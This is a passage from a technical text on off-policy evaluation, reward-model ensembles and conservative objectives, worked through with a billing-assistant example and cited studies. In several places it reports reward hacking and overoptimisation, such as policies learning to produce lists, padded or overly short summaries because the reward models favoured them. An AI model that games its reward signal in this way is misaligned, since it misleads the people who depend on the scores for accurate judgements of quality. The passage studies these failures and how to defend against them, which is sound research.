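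*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes DR as a default in many studies, but adds that the direct method is attractive in large recommender systems, where IPS performs poorly. A biased method can still choose well between policies if its error is the same for every candidate, because the error then cancels in the comparison, as estimator B's did. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compared how often each method picked the best of several policies. On two datasets with exactly known policy values, the direct method succeeded 83% of the time and IPS 61%. On three datasets from randomised trials, where the researchers had to estimate which policy was best, the figures were 54% and 55%. No method is safe to use everywhere, so an analyst needs a way to choose between them for the data in hand.

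### Cross-validating the estimates

Ordinary cross-validation compares predictions with held-out outcomes. Nobody has a held-out value for a policy that has never run. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2025), in *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation*, use an unbiased estimate of it as the target instead:

1. Split the log at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. Estimate the policy's value from the training part with the candidate method.
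3. Estimate the same value from the validation part with IPS or DR.
4. Record the squared difference between the two estimates.
5. Repeat for several random splits, ten in most of their experiments, and average the results.
6. Choose the method with the lowest average after adding a margin for how much its results varied, and apply it to the whole log.

The target may be very noisy, but noise alone doesn't favour any candidate. If the two parts of the log are independent, the expected squared difference is

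$$\text{variance of candidate}+\text{variance of target}+(\text{bias of candidate}-\text{bias of target})^2$$

With an unbiased target and the same split for every candidate, the result is the candidate's own mean squared error plus a constant. For the billing log, split into halves of 100 records with IPS as the target, the expected results are:

| Policy | DM | IPS | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always d | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
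| Always e | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

The direct method is best for policy d, because A is exact about d, but IPS is best for policy e. These results are averages over many possible logs. Repeatedly splitting a single log removes the random variation from the split, but not the chance error from having only four records of e.

The formula also shows why the target must be unbiased. If it is biased, a candidate with the same bias scores well. When Cief and colleagues used the direct method as the target, the procedure chose the direct method even where that method performed poorly.

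Cief and colleagues also found that the size of the split matters a great deal. Standard ten-fold cross-validation leaves only 10% of the log for the target, which is often the noisier of the two estimates. They instead divide the records in proportion to the two estimates' variances. In their tests, this helped more than the safety margin in step 6, which added nothing once the split was right.

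The researchers compared their cross-validation procedure with two earlier ones, SLOPE and PAS-IF, on nine classification datasets, using 500 runs. SLOPE goes through the candidates in order of variance, which the analyst must know, and stops when their confidence intervals no longer overlap. PAS-IF trains a neural network to split the log into two parts that look as if different policies had produced them. When choosing among DM, IPS and DR, cross-validation avoided the worst method and had lower error on average than SLOPE or PAS-IF. With DR as the target, it was significantly better than all the others on two datasets and never much worse. It still did well when the researchers changed the policy so that DR was no longer the best candidate.

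Cief and colleagues then tuned the settings of seven more elaborate estimators under 90 conditions. Where a theoretically recommended setting existed, it generally did best, and cross-validation often matched it. When they used cross-validation to choose both the estimator and its settings, the mean squared error was about a tenth of PAS-IF's. Cross-validation took about a tenth of a second per policy, compared with 14 seconds for PAS-IF.

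All of this concerns how accurate an estimate is for one fixed policy. Cief and colleagues leave policy learning to future work, because the chosen settings would then have to work for every policy the search might consider.

### Searching many policies against one log

Saito and Nomura (2024) studied such a search in *Hyperparameter Optimization Can Even be Harmful in Off-Policy Learning*. They simulated a choice among ten actions with yes-or-no rewards, so they could calculate every policy's true value. They built each candidate policy from a reward estimator fitted to 1,000 training records. The search varied the type of estimator, its settings and how strongly the policy favoured actions with high predicted rewards. It scored each candidate by IPS on 1,000 validation records and kept the one with the highest score in 1,000 trials.

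The search started from the logging policy and replaced it only when a candidate had a higher validation estimate. Saito and Nomura tried three logging policies, with true values of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.72. The best achievable value was about 0.74. They averaged the results over 25 runs.

The validation estimate kept rising in all three cases. True performance also improved when the logging policy chose at random. With the middling logging policy, the search had almost no effect on true performance. With the best logging policy, the search produced a policy significantly worse than the logging policy, although the validation estimate indicated a large improvement. Using DR in place of IPS gave similar results.

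IPS is unbiased for each candidate, so this is the optimiser's curse at work on validation data. Saito and Nomura separate its effect from the quality of the search. Let θ* be the settings with the highest true value V, $\tilde\theta$ the settings with the highest validation estimate $\hat V$, and $\hat\theta$ the settings the search returns. Then

$$\underbrace{V(\theta^*)-V(\hat\theta)}_{\text{true regret}}=\underbrace{\hat V(\tilde\theta)-\hat V(\hat\theta)}_{\text{validation regret}}+\underbrace{\big[\hat V(\hat\theta)-V(\hat\theta)\big]-\big[\hat V(\theta^*)-V(\theta^*)\big]}_{\text{difference in overestimates}}+C$$

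where $C=\hat V(\theta^*)-\hat V(\tilde\theta)$ doesn't depend on the search.

In the billing log, IPS ranks c highest, and with only five policies the company can check them all, so validation regret is zero. IPS overrates c by 0.05 and underrates d by 0.1375, so the two errors differ by 0.1875. The term C is 0.5625 − 0.65 = −0.0875. The three terms sum to 0.10, which is what the company loses by sending c instead of d.

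A better search algorithm reduces validation regret, but it may do so by finding candidates with larger overestimates. Saito and Nomura compared random search with an adaptive algorithm, which uses earlier results to decide what to try next. The adaptive algorithm reached higher validation estimates, but it also tried more candidates whose value IPS greatly overestimated. The true value of its policies was no higher than that of random search's policies with the two weaker logging policies, and was lower with the best one.

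Large weights make this problem much more serious. Saito and Nomura prove a limit that applies when each record contributes between 0 and 1 to the estimate. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 records, the winning estimate exceeds the best achievable value by at most 0.07, with 95% probability. But under IPS, one success with a propensity of 0.02 can contribute 50. The same calculation gives a limit of 3.5, which is useless because a success rate cannot exceed 1.

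They propose two corrections. One scores each candidate by a lower confidence bound instead of by the estimate itself. The other mixes each candidate $\hat\pi_t$ with the logging policy:

$$\pi_t=(1-\alpha_t)\,\hat\pi_t+\alpha_t\,\pi_0$$

The share $\alpha_t$ changes during the search. After each trial, a t-test compares the mixed policy with the logging policy. The trial scores 1 if the logging policy is significantly better, −1 if it is significantly worse, and 0 otherwise. With $\bar s_t$ as the average score so far and T as the planned number of trials,

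$$\alpha_t=\alpha_{\text{init}}+(1-\alpha_{\text{init}})\left(\frac tT\right)^{\gamma}\bar s_t$$

Suppose $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ is 0.5, and by the last trial the logging policy has won 60% of the tests and lost 10%. The average score is 0.5, so the final mixture gives the logging policy a share of 0.75. If the logging policy had won every test, the procedure would return it unchanged.

With the best logging policy, the corrected search no longer ended up significantly below that policy. With the random one, the corrected search improved more slowly but still finished far above its starting point. With the middling one, neither search improved much on average, but the corrected search was much more consistent.

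Saito and Nomura measured each correction's contribution with the best logging policy. The lower bound improved final performance by 1.6%, and mixing by 23.6%. This comparison favours mixing, since imitating the logging policy helps most when that policy is nearly optimal. The benefit was much smaller in a test on 100,000 records from a fashion website. With IPS, the corrections raised estimated clicks per thousand recommendations from 5.199 to 5.214, a gain of 0.3% averaged over five runs. The simulation is good evidence that an uncorrected search can do harm, but weaker evidence of how much the corrections would help in practice.

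### Repeated splits for small datasets

When there are few records, even the choice of which ones to hold out can determine which policy scores best. Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues studied this in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022). Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded sequences of decisions, such as a patient's treatment over several days, to learn policies for tasks with several steps.

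They prove that a single split can fail, using an example with 200 recorded sequences of which only three reach a large reward. A method needs at least one of the three in the training half to learn the best policy, and the validation half needs at least one to show that the policy is good. A random split puts all three in the same half with probability

$$2\times\frac{100}{200}\times\frac{99}{199}\times\frac{98}{198}=0.246$$

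An analyst who relies on one split therefore picks a poor method about a quarter of the time. Training on 80% of the data instead of half would raise that rate to 52%, mostly because all three good sequences would often land in the training part. The probability that averaging over half-and-half splits finds the best method approaches one as the number of splits grows. Repetition can't replace missing data, though, because if the log held only one good sequence, no split could put it in both halves.

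Their procedure, called Split-Select-Retrain, has four steps:

1. Split the data into random halves several times.
2. For each split, train every candidate method on one half and estimate the value of its policy on the other.
3. Choose the method with the highest average estimate.
4. Retrain that method on all the data.

The researchers tested it on eight datasets from simulators of sepsis treatment, tutoring and robot control. On one sepsis task with 1,000 patients, they chose among as many as 540 combinations of method and settings. Higher scores are better:

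| Selection method | True score of the chosen policy |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | −1.92 |
| Two-fold cross-validation | 0.74 |
| Two random splits | 2.40 |
| Five random splits | 6.75 |
| Best available candidate | 7.86 |

On all eight datasets, five random splits matched or beat every alternative, including a tournament method that compares candidates in pairs. Nie and colleagues attribute the poor results of five-fold cross-validation to its small validation sets. Random splits can overlap, so an analyst can add more of them without shrinking the validation half. The advantage of random splits narrowed as the dataset grew from 200 patients to 5,000.

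Skipping the split can be much worse. On one simulated robot task, Nie and colleagues trained 36 policies and picked the one whose own training method predicted the highest reward. That policy earned 328, while the best of the 36 earned 3,658.

Retraining on all the data improves the final policy, especially when data are scarce, but it leaves no unused records for measuring that policy's value. The average from step 3 can't replace that measurement, because it describes policies trained on half the data and was selected as the best result of a search.

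### What the log must contain

The most important requirement is coverage. If the assistant has never sent a reply in some situation, neither IPS nor DR can correct a mistake about it. Even a reply sent 2% of the time will be missing from about one in 57 logs of 200 records. If e were missing, IPS would estimate the value of always sending it as 0, and DR would give the same 0.80 as A.

A useful check is the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the billing log it is 12 for always sending d and 52 for a policy that sends d half the time and otherwise keeps the existing mix. Small departures from the logging policy are therefore much easier to evaluate than large ones. A company can also improve coverage in advance by having the assistant send d more often. With an accurate reward estimator, DR needs about 1,050 records to estimate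 the value of d to within a standard error of 0.05 if the assistant sends d 8% of the time, as it does now, but only 420 if it sends d 20% of the time.

The company also needs the propensities, preferably recorded by its software with each decision. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) notes that analysts often have to estimate them, which introduces bias into IPS. The estimates can be badly wrong if the choice depended on something missing from the log. If staff had sent d mainly to customers with simple questions, d would look better than it is, and weighting by its overall share wouldn't correct this.

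The weights are harder to control with language models because the propensity of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more probable, the response gets a weight of about 13,800. Logged outcomes are therefore more useful for comparing a few types of reply, or a few models that could answer, than for comparing policies token by token.

The recorded outcome must also be close to the true objective. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) warns against using off-policy scores to choose between reward definitions rather than between policies. If the company had recorded customers' ratings instead of solved problems, all three methods would estimate ratings.

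The estimates are most trustworthy for a short list of policies that the analyst fixed before looking at the validation records. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses DR to screen a prespecified set of policies, without training new ones against the estimates.

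## Combining several estimators

An analyst who can't tell which of several estimators is best can combine their scores. A group of estimators of the same objective combined in this way is called an *ensemble*. If the members overrate different replies, a search is less able to exploit any one member's mistakes.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Write $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_k$ for the scores that k members give to one reply. The three main rules for combining them are

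$$\text{mean}=\bar r=\frac1k\sum_j \hat r_j\qquad\quad \text{minimum}=\min_j \hat r_j$$

$$\text{variance-penalised mean}=\bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_j\big(\hat r_j-\bar r\big)^2$$

where λ sets how much disagreement among the members lowers the score.

Suppose the company fits three linear estimators to different samples of its billing calls. All three give reply d its true value of 0.70. The table shows two sets of scores they might give to reply e, which really solves 20% of problems. (No reply can solve 160% of problems, but a linear estimator can predict it.)

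| Reply | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| e, if one member is badly wrong | 1.60, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| e, if all three are badly wrong | 0.80, 0.78, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

If one member is badly wrong, the mean still recommends e, while the minimum and the variance penalty recommend d. If all three are badly wrong, every rule recommends e and the company loses 0.50. In the second case, the members have a *shared error*. Averaging can't remove it, and the cautious rules can't detect it because the members' estimates hardly differ.

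Caution can also lead to worse choices. Suppose the members score d at 0.70, 0.72 and 0.45, and all score c at its true value of 0.60. The minimum rule recommends c because one member scores d at only 0.45, and the company gets 0.10 less than it would from d. The mean of d's scores is 0.62, and subtracting half the variance barely changes it, so the other two rules recommend d.

The rules also respond differently to duplicates. If an ensemble contains estimator B and more than five near-copies of estimator A, the mean recommends e, while the minimum recommends d regardless of the number of copies.

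All three rules need comparable scores. The variance penalty depends on the units. If the company measured success in percentages instead of fractions, λ would have to be 100 times smaller to have the same effect. The minimum is sensitive to the constants that Bradley-Terry reward models can add to every score for a prompt. If one member's scores for a prompt are all five points lower than the others', that member's scores alone may determine which response wins. Eisenstein and colleagues introduced their training penalty on the sum of scores for this reason. These constants don't change which response has the highest mean.

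### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single expression:

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_j e^{-\hat r_j/\beta}\Big)$$

An adversary can give more weight to ensemble members with low scores, but incurs a penalty of β times the KL divergence from equal weights. If β is very large, the weights stay nearly equal and the result is close to the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score, and the result approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β).

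For the scores 1.60, 0.30 and 0.25, the formula gives 0.56 when β = 1, close to the 0.52 from subtracting half the variance from the mean. When β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.31, but the matching variance penalty gives −1.24. This is far below the lowest score, so no weighted average of the scores could produce it. A strong variance penalty can therefore be more pessimistic than taking the minimum, especially when the scores fall into two separate groups.

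Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the coefficient of the KL penalty used in training the policy, so that developers don't have to tune λ. They note that the two coefficients have different roles and needn't match, and they report no experiments. Coste and colleagues had earlier used λ = 0.1 in a PPO experiment that they also ran with a KL penalty of 0.01, for which the rule would give λ = 50. Developers should test the rule before relying on it.

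Small ensembles also measure variance poorly. With normally distributed scores, the variance calculated from five members has a typical relative error of 71%. Some responses will receive little penalty only because their five scores happen to be close together, and an extensive search will tend to select them.

### Five members with different seeds

The experiments that established ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation date from 2023 and used models that are small by today's standards. Coste and colleagues optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured the results with the gold reward model described earlier. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seed. They also ran a version with 25% of the training labels flipped, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

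For best-of-n with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single member by up to about 30% without label noise and up to about 75% with it. Taking the minimum of the members' scores or penalising their variance led to no overoptimisation, even with 12,500 responses per prompt, but taking the mean did lead to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

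Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no noticeable loss in performance. With a single reward model, stopping it took a penalty of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score.

During PPO training with noisy labels, disagreement among the ensemble members, measured by the variance of their scores, grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This supports the explanation that a policy optimising the mean moves towards responses that some members overrate, and that the penalty discourages this.

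Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but adding a fifth model usually helped little. Most reasonable values of λ worked well. Ensembles also helped when the reward models were larger or had more training data, so their benefit didn't come only from making up for weak reward models.

The experiment's design favoured ensembles because randomly flipped labels don't consistently reward any particular kind of response, whereas real raters may consistently prefer long or reassuring ones. The experiment is good evidence that ensembles help with random errors, but it provides little evidence about whether they help with errors that all the members learn from their raters.

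### Members with different pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data instead, and found that ensembles helped less. They built two kinds of five-member ensemble from the 25 reward models per task and size described earlier. The members of a *fine-tuning ensemble* start from the same pretrained model, while the members of a *pretraining ensemble* come from separate pretraining runs with different seeds.

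The table gives results for reward models with 3 billion parameters choosing the best of 64 Reddit summaries. A larger reward model judged how often the chosen summary was better than one from the reference policy.

| Rule | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% |

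A single reward model averaged 85.3%, so the choice of ensemble members mattered more than the rule for combining them. The plain mean did best, except with the smallest reward models, where the cautious rules were slightly ahead. That exception is consistent with the results of Coste and colleagues, who used small reward models, noisy labels and a much harder search. All three conditions make large individual errors more likely to decide the winner.

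The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may have shared their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a separate language model as the judge. It also rated outputs obtained with ensembles above those obtained with single reward models. In best-of-n, the advantage of pretraining ensembles was statistically significant for summaries but not for dialogue.

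Under reinforcement learning, ensembles delayed overoptimisation without always preventing it. The clearest example comes from dialogue with the smallest reward models, where the researchers halved the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025. The larger model's average score for the resulting policy fell in every case:

| Reward used in training | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
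| Mean of fine-tuning ensemble | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Mean of pretraining ensemble | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Measured overoptimisation was higher with the separate judge than with the larger reward model, so tests that use the same preference data may make ensembles look safer than they are.

### Failures that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that their policies had learned from the reward models. They found five that pretraining ensembles didn't prevent:

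- About 8% of the dialogue replies in the preference data were lists, with little difference between preferred and rejected replies. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's replies were lists.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries, but none of the data resembled the result.
- Those summaries also copied passages from the original posts that were about twice as long.
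- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became very short.
- Those short summaries also left out most specific details, such as numbers.

All the reward models favoured very short summaries, which are an easy way to avoid factual mistakes. Ensembles gave only small gains on summarization, and ensembles of separately pretrained models did little better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning.

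Ensembles often give useful warnings about responses near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training change how a response is classified. But far from the training data, all the members may extrapolate in the same way. For example, the company's data include long billing replies with worked calculations but no short ones. If five analysts each fit a linear estimator to these data with the same penalty on large weights, all five will predict that a short reply with a calculation solves about 60% of problems.

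### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five has to score every response five times. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, proposed a cheaper method called weight averaging:

1. Start from one pretrained language model.
2. Fine-tune M reward models from it, varying the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings.
3. Average each parameter across the M models.
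4. Use the resulting single model as the reward model.

For linear estimators, averaging the weights gives the same scores as averaging the predictions. For neural networks, the two methods can give different scores. For example, a network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. If one copy has weights of 1 and 1 and another has −1 and −1, both return the input unchanged, but a network with their average weights, 0 and 0, always returns zero.

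Weight averaging therefore works only if the models remain similar enough for their parameters to play the same roles. Ramé and colleagues rely on a property called *linear mode connectivity*. If $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the parameters of two reward models and λ lies between 0 and 1, it requires that

$$\mathrm{Acc}\big((1-\lambda)\phi_1+\lambda\phi_2\big)\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_1)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Acc}(\phi_2)$$

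where Acc is accuracy on test comparisons. In their experiments this held for reward models that shared their pretraining. It generally fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random weights. To add some variety, the researchers started their reward models from different checkpoints of one fine-tuning run.

Ramé and colleagues argue that weight averaging handles wrong labels better than score averaging does. The two-weight network shows how this could happen. Suppose one of five members has learned a spurious feature, with weights of 1 and 1, while the other four have weights of 0 and 0. Averaging their scores keeps one fifth of the feature's effect. Averaging their weights gives 0.2 and 0.2, whose product is 0.04, so one twenty-fifth of the effect remains. But if all five members have learned the feature, both methods keep its whole effect, so weight averaging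 doesn't remove shared errors either.

In summarisation experiments, a policy trained with the weight-averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Performance also held up for longer during training as the number of averaged models (M) increased from 2 to 6 to 10. A stand-in for human raters judged these comparisons, and the 79.4% figure does not show how weight averaging compares with a full ensemble.

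Weight averaging requires reward models that share the same pretraining, so it cannot use varied pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found was the most useful kind of diversity. It also gives only one score per response, so a developer cannot penalise disagreement between the models. Its advantage is that scoring takes less compute.

Other methods save money by sharing most of the network. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles with one shared network and several final scoring layers, and others whose members each add a small set of trainable parameters using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). According to its review, one comparison found the LoRA ensembles more effective against overoptimisation. That makes sense, because members that can change more of the network can differ more in their errors.

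### How many members an ensemble is really worth

Why five members can be worth little more than one is easiest to see from the variance of their average error. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from a standard formula for the mean of k members:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac1k+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right)$$

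This is the variance that a smaller ensemble with independent errors would have. The size of that smaller ensemble is the *effective* number of members:

$$k_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With five members and a correlation of 0.6, it is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ:

| Correlation between errors | Effective size of five members | Effective size of very many members |
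|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.6, doubling the ensemble from five members to ten raises its effective size only from 1.5 to 1.6. Keeping five members but lowering the correlation to 0.3 raises the effective size to 2.3.

Afrin and Shihab connect this variance to regret. Suppose an ensemble picks the highest-scoring of K candidate responses, and its average error has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. The expected regret, compared with the best of the K candidates, is then at most

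$$2\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

Regret can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest of the K errors, so the proof applies the earlier limit on the largest error to both. With 16 candidates and σ = 1, the resulting limit is 4.7 for one estimator, 3.9 for five estimators whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, and 2.1 for five with independent errors.

These limits are much higher than typical regret. When Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates, using normal errors, average regret never exceeded 12% of the limit. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how correlation affects regret than for predicting how large regret will be. The proof also covers a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay centred on zero and light-tailed after each step. Training a policy against an ensemble can break that condition,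 since the policy may learn which errors raise its score.

### Why scores can't reveal shared error

A developer might hope to estimate the shared error from the members' scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further information or assumptions. Leaving out constants for each prompt, member j's score for response y is

$$\hat r_j(y)=r(y)+e_j(y)$$

where r is the true value and $e_j$ the member's error. Now take any function h(y), add it to the true value and subtract it from every member's error. The scores are exactly the same:

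$$\hat r_j(y)=\big[r(y)+h(y)\big]+\big[e_j(y)-h(y)\big]$$

When three members of the ensemble score reply e at 0.80, 0.78 and 0.82, its true value could be 0.80, with errors of 0, −0.02 and 0.02. It could also be 0.20, with errors of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.62. No calculation on the three scores can distinguish these cases, and adding a thousand more members might not help. The company needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as customers' actual outcomes.

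If researchers measure every member's error against the same imperfect outside judge, the judge's random mistakes look like an error that all the members share. The resulting estimates of correlation between the members' errors may therefore be too high.

### Tests on reward models from several families

That caution applies to one of Afrin and Shihab's own experiments. They took five public reward models from three families and used another reward model as the judge of quality. An ensemble of four had an effective size of about 1.5. With 32 candidates from one small language model, replacing a single reward model with this ensemble reduced the overestimate of the winning response's quality from 1.19 to 0.80, but reduced regret only from 1.80 to 1.62. Results for a second language model were similar. The study tested only one four-member combination, so it can't separate the benefit of more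 members from the quality of those particular members.

A second experiment used school maths problems, with an exact answer check instead of the judge. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 combinations of their five reward models, each choosing among the same 32 answers from a small language model. Averaged over 120 test problems, the full ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the members did individually, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8 points.

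In the same study, taking the plain mean of all five reward models selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the 120 problems. The minimum, the variance-based penalty and a method that gave less weight to correlated models each reached 10.8%, or one more problem. The single reward model that had scored best on separate problems reached 7.5%. None of these differences from the mean was statistically reliable.

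The language model in this test solved only about 3% of problems per attempt. Even a perfect choice among its 32 answers would have been correct for only about 37% of the test problems. A small gain here is weak evidence of how much ensembles would help with stronger models, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer a complicated rule to the mean.

### Disagreement as a warning

Measuring uncertainty by how much an ensemble's members disagree requires no new labels. In 2022, Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving tested this on language reward models, training each member on a different random resample of the data. Afrin and Shihab report that the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its actual error. Collecting new labels where the members disagreed most worked no better than choosing examples at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because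 they all came from one pretrained model. The later finding that ensembles do better when their members are pretrained separately supports this explanation.

The variance formula suggests a further reason. If the members' constants for each prompt have been removed, the expected variance among their scores is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{k-1}{k}\,(1-\rho)$$

The disagreement among members and the variance of their average error add up to exactly σ², the error variance of each member. For five members with σ = 1 and independent errors, disagreement is 0.80 and the variance of the average error is 0.20. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, disagreement falls to 0.32 and the variance of the average error rises to 0.68. So if two ensembles have equally accurate members, the one whose members disagree more has the more accurate average.

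The success of the variance penalty in Coste and colleagues' experiments suggests that disagreement can still help in judging individual responses. But agreement isn't evidence of accuracy unless something else shows that the members make different errors.

Studies since then have found that language models often make the same mistakes. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2025 study by Elliot Kim and colleagues that found the errors of more than 350 models were substantially correlated, even between models with different architectures and providers. They also cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli, in which nine advanced models from seven families, used as judges, were together worth only about two independent votes. Choosing members from different companies is a sensible start, but someone still has to measure whether their errors differ.

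Correlations between pairs of estimators don't determine how often all the estimators in an ensemble are wrong at once, as Josef Chen showed in 2026. Suppose three estimators are each wrong half the time, and no two estimators' errors are correlated. If the errors are fully independent, all three are wrong one time in eight. But if the third is wrong exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong one time in four. If the third is wrong exactly when only one of the others is wrong, all three are never wrong together. A developer who wants to know how often all the estimators fail together has to count those cases directly.

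Afrin and Shihab also trained policies by DPO on the prompts where reward models disagreed most, and compared them with policies trained on random prompts. Over three training seeds, the average gain was 0.023 points on a separate reward model's scale, with a 95% interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three seeds are too few to tell whether choosing prompts this way gives a useful gain.

### Building a varied ensemble

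The evidence favours starting with reward models from different pretrained models, provided each is accurate enough to include. Using public models avoids the need to pretrain several from scratch. If only one suitable pretrained model is available, different seeds still help against random errors, and four or five members are usually enough. Each member should normally learn from all the training data. Coste and colleagues avoided splitting the data between members because smaller training sets produce less accurate reward models.

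Variety in pretraining doesn't correct a bias in the labels, such as raters' preference for reassuring messages. The company could train one member on ratings and another on whether customers could still log in a week later. Because the two would measure slightly different things, the company would then have to put them on a common scale using separate data and decide how much weight to give each. Outcome data should get more weight when the ratings are known to miss something important.

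The company can use a small set of checked outcomes to estimate how strongly the members' errors are correlated. The replies it checks should come from the policy it plans to deploy, or from one optimised about as hard, since members that make different errors on ordinary replies may make the same errors on optimised ones. If two members are nearly identical, dropping one saves money and avoids counting nearly the same estimate twice in the mean.

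The mean is a reasonable default when the ensemble's members are varied and fairly accurate. A cautious rule is more useful when labels are noisy, the reward models are small and the search is intensive. The minimum needs no tuning, but a single pessimistic member can set the combined score. The variance penalty is less extreme, but it requires choosing λ on data that reflect the planned optimisation.

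An ensemble of five requires five training runs and five scores for every response. Best-of-16 then takes 80 scores per prompt instead of 16, and PPO needs five for each response the policy writes during training. Weight averaging and shared networks reduce this computation by making the members more alike. Pretraining five models takes far more compute than fine-tuning five copies of one, and is probably worthwhile only for a developer who already needs those models.

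An ensemble's gain may be too small to justify the expense when optimisation is light, or when the members' errors have a correlation near 0.9, since five members are then equivalent to only about 1.1 independent ones. An ensemble is also a poor remedy for an error that the developer suspects its members share. If all the company's estimators favour reply e because they learned from the same four lucky calls, training five more on those calls won't help. The company would do better to call more customers who received e.

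## Optimising a conservative objective

The minimum and the variance penalty lower a reply's score when an ensemble's members disagree about it. An analyst with a single estimator can be cautious in the same way if they have some measure of how uncertain each estimate is. A *conservative objective* reduces each option's estimated value according to that uncertainty, and the analyst picks the option with the highest value after the reduction. Researchers often call this approach pessimism.

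### Maximising a lower bound

The usual conservative objective is a *lower confidence bound*, a figure that the true value probably exceeds. Suppose the company has 500 billing records in the usual proportions, along with estimator A's predictions. If n(a) is the number of records for reply a, the company can rank replies by

$$L(a)=\hat r(a)-\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{n(a)}}$$

The penalty contains a square root because the standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records. The number κ sets the degree of caution. The table shows L(a) for five values of κ.

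| Reply type | Records | Estimate | κ = 0.5 | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 | κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 200 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| b | 150 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| c | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| d | 40 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.09 |
| e | 10 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.17 | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Reply chosen | | | e | d | c | b | a |
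| Its true value | | | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The company still picks e when κ is below about 0.63, and solves only 20% of problems. It picks d, the best reply, when κ is between about 0.63 and 1.72, c up to about 2.72, b up to about 4.57, and a above that. Always sending a solves fewer problems than the existing mix, which solves 54.5%, so too much caution can leave the company worse off than making no change.

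The company can avoid that outcome by treating the existing mix as a sixth option. All 500 records come from the mix, so its lower bound is about 0.545 − κ/√500. This is higher than d's lower bound when κ is above about 1.37, so the company then keeps its current policy.

A κ of 1.52 would make all five lower bounds correct at once with at least 95% probability if each estimate were the plain average of its own records. But A's error on e is too large for that assumption. With a true rate of 20%, ten calls produce eight or more successes only about once in 13,000 tries, so most of the error must have another source, such as extrapolation from other replies. At κ = 1.52, the lower bound for e is 0.32, still above its true value. The rule still picks d over e, because the penalty only has to push e's lower bound below d's.

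### Why the regret depends on the best policy

Suppose the company knows a margin u(a) for every reply, and each estimate lies within its margin of the true value. The lower bound is then $L(a)=\hat r(a)-u(a)$. Write $\hat a$ for the reply with the highest lower bound and $a^*$ for the truly best reply. Then

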